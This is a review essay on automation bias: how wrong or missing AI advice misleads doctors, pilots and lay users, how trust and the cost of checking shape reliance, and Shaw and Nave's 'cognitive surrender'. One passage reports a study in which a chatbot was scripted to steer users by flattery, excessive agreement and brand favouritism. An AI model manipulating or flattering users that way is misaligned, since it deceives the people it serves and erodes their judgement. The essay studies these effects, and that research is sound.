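In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, some participants steered the arm by hand along an orange line that marked the suggested path, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The line was correct for six runs, then led into a table. Participants with the autopilot did better while the line was correct but worse when it was wrong. The line alone helped people when it was correct and did little harm when it was wrong, perhaps because they still had to watch where they were steering.

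The life-support experiment did not show this pattern. One version of the aid gave only a diagnosis, a second added a list of actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student approved. Respectively, 43%, 50% and 36% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The versions also gave the same wrong diagnosis and differed only in what came after it, so this is a weaker test than the icing study of whether a command misleads more than a description.

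Wickens argues that designers can keep the benefits of a high degree of automation if they also show people the data behind the advice. In an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control, an aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another one. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft in profile, so they could see differences in height. The aid's first failure hurt their performance far less than it hurt the others'. They could check the advice more easily because they could see the conflict it would create instead of having to work it out.

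### Wrong advice and missing advice

The error rates in the Skitka experiment, 65% with wrong advice and 41% with none, suggest that wrong advice is worse, but the comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different events, and pressing a button on command is a different task from noticing a gauge without a prompt. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, made a cleaner comparison. Their participants used a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice mainly slowed people down.

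People who expect a diagnosis can tell when it is missing and can then diagnose the problem themselves. A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice because it looks like the correct ones before it. This may not be true of warning systems, where people also see no message when nothing is wrong. Skitka's students could tell whether the system had missed an event only by reading the gauges.

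## What wrong machine advice does to doctors

Doctors face the same difficulty with computer-aided detection, software that marks areas of a medical image where it finds signs of disease. In breast screening, a reader examines the mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. When the software marks nothing, the reader has to examine the whole image to check whether the software missed a cancer.

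### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the R2 ImageChecker program. A standard analysis found no net effect on detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. But an average near zero can result from help on some cases and harm on others. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, too few to study separately.

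Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the program's marks and on average recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not expected this and could not tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were just hard to see, so they showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers. Among the cancers whose films the program had left entirely unmarked, readers with the program found 21% and readers without it found 46%.

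These cancers were evidently hard to detect, since even the unaided readers missed more than half. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Still, the group with the program did worse despite having more highly qualified readers. Radiologists made up 12 of its 20 readers, compared with 6 of the 19 in the group without it.

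Part of the drop may reflect the readers' sensible use of a program whose record had worsened without warning. It had missed about 3 cancers in 10 in the trial and now missed 2 in 3, but the researchers made the cases resemble those in the trial so that nobody would notice. An earlier evaluation had found that the program caught around 90% of cancers, and in the new set it left 27% of healthy cases unmarked. Anyone who believed those two figures would conclude that it was nearly three times as likely to leave a healthy woman's film unmarked as a cancer patient's. An unmarked film would then be a good reason for some reassurance.

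Readers respond to current AI in much the same way. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that missed 14 of the 40 cancers. According to the results published in July 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median detection rate on the cancers the AI missed was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also made slightly fewer eye fixations on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47, but such a small change probably explains little of the drop.

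False marks on healthy breasts did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. False marks may be easy to dismiss because readers can check the marked spot themselves. The tool also displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. Alternatively, readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which would have produced both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The experiment cannot rule this out, because everyone used the AI second.

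### Wrong verdicts and the value of experience

Some software assesses the whole case instead of marking a spot. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is, and gave them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

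Two smaller experiments also compared doctors by experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half the estimates were deliberately wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were further on and had completed a breast imaging rotation. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false.

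The table shows how often each group was right. The figures for Dratsch's experiment come from a review by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Task and comparison | Least experienced | Intermediate | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms: right advice, then wrong advice | 79.7%, 19.8% | 81.3%, 24.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Choosing what to do in written breast cases: right advice, then wrong advice | 77.3%, 45.3% | – | 90.7%, 89.3% |
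| Calling brain scans unremarkable: no AI, then a false AI mark | 63.3%, 23.3% | 60.0%, 46.7% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. Wrong advice barely affected the advanced trainees and the most experienced brain-scan readers, while even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The two smaller experiments are weak evidence that wrong advice doesn't mislead experts, because one had only ten advanced trainees and the other's percentages for each group come from 30 readings.

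Experience seems to help trainees recognize when the AI is wrong. On a five-point scale, advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early trainees it was 4 and 3, so they somewhat doubted the wrong estimates, but not enough to overrule them. When the AI gave a cancer a falsely low risk, early trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. The written cases described the findings, so trainees only had to interpret them. Dratsch's radiologists also had to find the signs in an image, which may be why expertise protected them less.

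Dratsch's figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without advice. Right advice probably improved their ratings, in which case the drop in accuracy overstates the harm done by wrong advice. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their ratings, so they may have taken less care than usual.

The experiment greatly overstates how many mistakes a good system would cause, because 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. At that error rate, a very experienced radiologist would rate about 71% of cases correctly overall. If the system were wrong in only 2 cases in 100 and the radiologist responded the same way, the figure would be about 82%. But the experiment may understate how often people follow each wrong suggestion, since repeated errors put them on their guard.

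Wrong advice from a human expert may mislead doctors about as much as wrong advice from an AI. Gaube and colleagues (2021), cited by Sánchez, gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by similar amounts.

### Faulty advice from language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can give a diagnosis and the reasons for it in equally fluent prose whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to errors in such advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose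 six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the others, the researchers inserted a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. According to Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, trained doctors should be able to identify these errors.

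Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with faulty advice got about 62% of the cases with errors right, instead of the 90% or so they would otherwise have got. Reading a faulty recommendation probably had an even larger effect, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all.

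The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied mistakes an AI made on its own, which may differ from those researchers invent. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An AI assistant followed each conversation and produced possible diagnoses, which it displayed to the doctor in 140 randomly assigned consultations and hid in the other 120. The hidden diagnoses show how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

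The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations, or 38%. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the AI would probably be wrong less often in an ordinary clinic. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the AI's suggestion.

| | Suggestion displayed | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| AI wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

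Doctors made 57% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestions and 40% when the suggestions were hidden, so the advice can't explain all of the shared mistakes. Doctors probably made many of them without advice because cases that mislead a language model often mislead doctors too. The difference between the two rates, 17 points after adjustment, could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

Showing doctors the AI's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. These are raw counts from a small study, but they show little sign that doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. Doctors still benefited, because the AI was right more often than not. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

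That gain is probably larger than it would be in practice, since the doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant added 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and subtracted 8 on the easiest. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how unaided doctors did in the same study, so some cases counted as hard because those doctors happened to do badly on them. This would exaggerate the gain on hard cases, and chance may likewise explain part of the loss on easy ones.

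### When the advice is right

Experiments that focus on an AI's errors leave out most of what it does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals received right or wrong AI advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate than people who had none. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. If so, someone who was right half the time would then be right about 91% of the time.

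The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported a study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. AI has also increased detection in large randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy.

The benefit is less certain when the AI offers a diagnosis in words. Sánchez's review includes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with the usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed right answers that conflicted with their first impressions, which would be under-reliance, or asked GPT-4 poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models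 on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology trial in which advice in two formats raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### A chatbot with real patients

All of these language-model experiments used written cases or simulated patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in two hospitals in western China with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or accompanying relatives. Two-thirds of the patients talked to the chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing the specialist. It took their history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

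Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report. The consultation then averaged 3.1 minutes when the patient had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. A report read so quickly before such a short consultation might replace the doctor's own reasoning, so the researchers looked for signs of this in the clinical notes. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, did little better than guessing at identifying from the notes which patients had used the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They considered this compelling evidence that the doctors were not adopting the chatbot's output directly.

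That conclusion seems too strong. If the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied its diagnosis and one who reached the same diagnosis independently would write similar notes. If it was wrong for one patient in 20 and the specialists copied every mistake, only 5% of the notes would be wrong because of the chatbot, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the difference.

A separate comparison of the chatbot's reports with the doctors' notes found that the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. This does not settle the matter either, because high agreement could come from a good chatbot or from doctors copying a mediocre one. The trial provides some evidence that the chatbot did not change specialists' decisions wholesale, but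 little evidence about what they did when it was wrong.

### Planted errors and the cost of checking

These results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Qazi's group planted errors and scored the doctors against known answers, while Tao's group compared the notes of patients who had used the chatbot with those of patients who had not. Both results could be true of the same doctors if they usually followed the chatbot and it was usually right.

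Researchers can measure over-reliance with few participants by planting errors, but they then choose the error rate themselves. It was 30% in Dratsch's experiment and 50% in the vignettes with faulty advice. These rates don't show how often a real system will mislead doctors. It is less clear whether doctors catch planted errors more easily than real ones. An error that a trained doctor should recognise may be easier to catch than a model's own mistake on a case that confuses everyone, and the Madrid doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice. But planted errors may be harder to catch in simple cases, where a good model would rarely go wrong and doctors have little reason to expect a mistake.

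Written cases also give a doctor who has doubts only the text to check, whereas with a real patient the doctor can ask another question or repeat an examination. But a consultation of about three minutes may leave little time for that, and a doctor with a queue outside may check less than a volunteer in an experiment. It is therefore unclear whether over-reliance would be milder with real patients.

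Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that the ease of checking explains much of the pattern. A mark on an image directs the doctor to one spot, which takes a moment to inspect. Checking a language model's diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who could do it quickly would hardly need the advice. The screening experiment by Taib's group fits this hypothesis well. With the same readers and the same tool, false marks did no apparent harm, while missing marks were followed by a large drop in detection. With the brain scans, however, inexperienced readers accepted false marks that experts dismissed, which suggests that a mark is easy to check only for someone who can recognise what is there.

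*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of doctors trained to use AI, provides more direct evidence. Both groups received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, that group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the judgements of three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group. Doctors could use the signals to decide which recommendations to check most closely. But some may simply have followed the traffic light, relying on the three other models instead of ChatGPT.

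Showing the model's reasoning does not necessarily make its advice easier to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered, saw a model's response and answered again. After a biased response, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to work out the right answer.

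The Madrid results show that doctors can benefit even from advice they cannot easily check, if it is right often enough. Their diagnoses moved towards the AI's, which helped in most cases and may have hurt in the others. It is unknown whether this happens with real patients. To find out, researchers could have an AI diagnose every patient, show its diagnosis to the doctor for a random half, and compare the two groups on the cases where the AI was wrong. That comparison was not possible in the Chinese trial, because patients in the control group never used the chatbot and it therefore made no suggestions for them.

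## Trust and the decision to check

A doctor with three minutes for each patient cannot verify everything an AI suggests, so some suggestions go unchecked. People may check the machines they distrust and accept the output of the rest. Or they may check when an error would be serious and checking is easy. Correcting people's opinion of a machine should help if they trust it too much, but it may change little if checking takes too long.

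Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could come to harm. In their account, experience shapes beliefs about the machine, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the plant by hand because there is no time to switch over or because switching takes more effort than it saves.

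### How trust grows and falls

In 1992 Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Trust rose while the plant ran well and dropped when a fault occurred. Afterwards it came back over several runs instead of all at once. The researchers described this with an equation in which some trust carries over from each run to the next. In simplified form,

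trust now = *k* × (trust after the last run) + *a* × (performance) − *b* × (size of the fault),

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *k* is 0.6 and a fault takes 20 points off an operator's trust. If the plant then runs perfectly, trust is still 12 points short after the next run, about 7 after the second and about 4 after the third.

Lee and Moray also suggested that operators compare their trust in the controllers with their confidence in their own skill. On that model, someone with only moderate trust in a machine will still use it if they trust themselves less. Many junior doctors may be in this position.

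Only failures that people see can lower their trust. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted the GPS as much in the last hour as in the first, because nothing they looked at showed that it had failed. Muir and Moray (1996), who also used a pasteurisation plant, found that operators used the automation they trusted, did the work by hand where they distrusted it, and monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. Trust can therefore persist because people who trust a machine watch it less, see fewer of its failures and have less reason to revise their opinion.

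The basis of early trust is less clear. Muir and Moray concluded that trust depends first on faith in the machine, then on how dependable it seems, and finally on how predictable it is. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

Even well-informed trust can be too coarse to guide checking. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and they distinguish two other properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. If someone trusts a chatbot equally for grammar and for legal citations, their trust has low specificity, and they may judge the chatbot correctly on average but still check the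 wrong things.

### Why stated trust is a weak guide

Trust alone does not seem to decide whether people check an AI's advice. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People who reported more trust in AI followed the steered recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance.

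Muir and Moray had found a high correlation between trust and use. Their result probably differs because their operators rated the particular plant they were running, whereas a general question about AI covers everything from spam filters to chatbots. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors check a diagnostic program would learn little from asking whether they trust AI. Asking about that program would be better, and recording how often they open the evidence would be better still.

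People can also notice a problem and still follow the advice. In the steering experiment, people who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's manipulative turns, yet they followed its recommendations about as often as others did. Compliance was highest, at 77%, when the chatbot used flattery and excessive agreement, which participants flagged only 4% of the time.

### Aversion and appreciation

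Trust can also fall further than a machine's record justifies. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. Participants first saw forecasts from the model, the human, both or neither. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

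Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities, such as a song's place in the charts, and revised their answers after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

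The findings are compatible, because people in the first set of experiments saw the algorithm make mistakes before they chose, whereas those in the second received its advice without a record of its errors. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see mistakes. Expertise also lowers trust. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports, from work led by Susanne Gaube, that highly experienced users can distrust AI too much.

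In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays. They compared how far the radiologists' estimates moved after they saw an AI's prediction with how far the estimates should have moved under the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image. If a shadow in the image misleads both, they can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements.

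This is consistent with the evidence that wrong AI advice misleads radiologists, because a person can follow many of a machine's errors and still, on average, give its advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, although the same participants accepted most of the AI's errors.

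### When a check is worth its cost

Treating a check as a purchase shows why people skip some and make others. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss the error would cause and *c* the verification cost. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to repair. Checking saves time on average if the machine is wrong more than 4% of the time, since at that rate each check prevents an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 minutes of repair work.

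| Situation | Expected saving | Cost | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong 2% of the time | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No |
| Machine wrong 10% of the time | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Wrong 10% of the time, but a check finds only one error in ten | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No |
| Wrong 10% of the time, but the checker bears a tenth of the loss | 0.5 minutes to the checker | 2 minutes | Not for the checker |

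On these figures, an operator is right never to check the 2% machine. Neville Moray, who worked on both pasteurisation experiments, made a more general version of this point in 2003. He argued that experimenters cannot call an operator complacent without knowing how often an ideal operator would look, which they seldom work out. An operator with several displays will sometimes be looking at one when another fails, even with the best possible schedule. Moray distinguished complacent operators, who look less than they should, from sceptical ones, who look more than they should, and called the right amount "eutactic".

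The argument is sound, but it justifies skipping fewer checks than it might seem to, because the loss from a missed failure can be very large. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. If the chance of an unnoticed GPS failure had been one in 100,000 each hour, an hourly comparison with the Loran-C receiver would have been worth about $70, much more than a minute of an officer's time.

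The person who skips a check often does not bear the loss. A radiologist who skips one saves two minutes, but the patient is harmed if a cancer is missed. In the last row of the table, checking is worth 5 minutes to everyone combined but only half a minute to the person doing it, so a rational employee will skip it. Better calibrated trust would not help if that employee already knows the machine's error rate exactly.

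The formula also assumes that people know *p*. In practice they learn it partly by checking, so an early check improves their estimate of *p* as well as possibly catching an error. And *p* varies from case to case. A machine that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 10% of the time on a recognisable fifth of its cases and never on the rest. The best policy would then be to check only that fifth, but someone who knows only the average error rate could not work this out.

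The chance *d* deserves as much attention as the others, because people easily overestimate it. Some students in the life-support simulation opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the effort of checking gained them nothing.

### What explanations change

Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors by exposing bad reasoning. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations also made people follow the AI more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

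Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for instance, requires reading the passage anyway. In five studies, they asked a total of 731 people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

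In the first study, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not clearly in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. In a large maze, the route let participants check the AI's answer by following a line and looking for walls, instead of having to solve the maze themselves.

The second study gave the route as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted line but led to more over-reliance, and was no better than giving the answer with no explanation. In the third study, the part of a wrong route beyond the first wall appeared in blue, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of over-reliance may be somewhat above zero.

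In the fourth study, over-reliance fell when participants earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each maze they got right. The fifth study used participants' choices to put a money value on the explanations. Participants valued the explanations more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to read.

In the formula, highlighting lowers *c*, the blue line also raises *d*, and the bonus raises *L*. Over-reliance moved in the predicted direction each time, which is good evidence that people partly choose how much to check. However, the first three studies are not fully independent, because the second and third reused participants from the first. The maze is also an unusually favourable case, because a route out of it completely proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall is visibly wrong. Most explanations from real AI systems list the features that influenced an answer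 or give plausible reasons for it, and a person can fully understand such an explanation without learning whether the answer is right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues regard cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance of a machine's answer, as another way of changing these costs.

### Showing the machine's confidence

A confidence display affects *p* instead, by showing people which outputs are more likely to be wrong so that they can focus their checks on those. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing on the wings or tail. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in the current diagnosis. Those with the display stalled less often, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse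 their first response when it was not working.

That last result matters because a pilot in icing has little time to check anything before acting. The pilot tests the diagnosis by acting on it, and a pilot who knows that the diagnosis is unreliable will more readily take the aircraft's behavior as evidence against it.

A confidence display helps people decide what to check only if its figures are accurate. If a system is most confident when it is wrong, the display steers people away from checking its errors. Many AI products give no confidence figure. According to Communications of the ACM, this is sometimes because the model has no way to calculate one. Ratings from other models, like the traffic lights in the trial with doctors, are one substitute.

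### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

A language model's fluency can mislead people about both *p* and *c*. The text gives few clues that a check is needed, and because the answer comes with reasons, reading it can feel like checking it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe what they argue is a new phenomenon, cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning.

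Their theory extends the familiar division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. It adds a System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by AI. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they believe System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

They ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in the combined analysis. Participants answered seven questions of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT on the same page. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

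The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. After opening it, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

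Wrong advice clearly did harm, but less than the 79.8% figure suggests. Some people who followed the advice would have given the same answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people reach by themselves, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, its wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of those questions.

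Access to the chatbot also helped overall. People with access scored about 51% across its right and wrong answers, about 5 points more than people without it. If they had kept behaving the same way, they would have gained from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a better system may be the best policy. Participants in this experiment were not paid for each correct answer and got no feedback on the chatbot's mistakes, so they had little to gain from checking.

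In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but people followed its wrong answers about as often as before (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, an improvement that richer explanations had not produced. Everyone in that group got both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

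However, the payments and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. They raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the advice was wrong, but also from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one question each person answered without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with payments and feedback and about 12 points without them, a difference that could well be due to chance. Apparently people worked harder on all the questions.

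### Is surrender something new?

The experiments show that people often adopt a chatbot's wrong answers to tricky puzzles. They are weaker evidence of surrender as a state of mind, because Shaw and Nave inferred it from the result. In the combined analysis, when someone opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they counted following it as surrender and replacing it with the right answer as offloading. Of these trials, 73.2% were surrender, 19.7% were offloading and 7.1% were failed attempts to override. This method would count people as having surrendered even if they thought hard about the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing. It also counts people as offloading when they reject the chatbot's answer and work out their own, although they have handed over little of the thinking.

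The idea is also close to automation bias. Shaw and Nave say automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. That distinction may prove useful for describing people who consult a chatbot all day, but a single session with seven puzzles cannot show a lasting disposition. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used one type of task in a controlled setting and did not follow anyone over time.

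Another objection is that a wrong answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test does not always show a failure to reflect. Levy (2022) argued in *What does the CRT measure?*, before these experiments, that people may do badly on the test through rational processes. If Levy is right, accepting the same wrong answer from a chatbot does not always show a failure to reflect either.

The test scores did relate to personality in ways that suggest effort matters. People who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. People who reported more trust in AI were more affected, and the link was stronger than one would expect from the 0.22 correlation in the steering experiment. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so having just relied on a chatbot may have led some of them to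 report more trust.

Other researchers have quickly taken up the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students who studied mathematics with generative AI retained less, although calculators and search engines had saved time without that loss. The explanation is plausible, but the students' results do not show how closely they read the AI's answers, and someone who reads a worked solution closely may still learn less than someone who produces it.

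*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. People often look something up because they have admitted they don't know it, so this effect could reduce checking. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and it is unknown whether a mostly accurate AI has the same effect. They also did not directly measure whether people checked anything.

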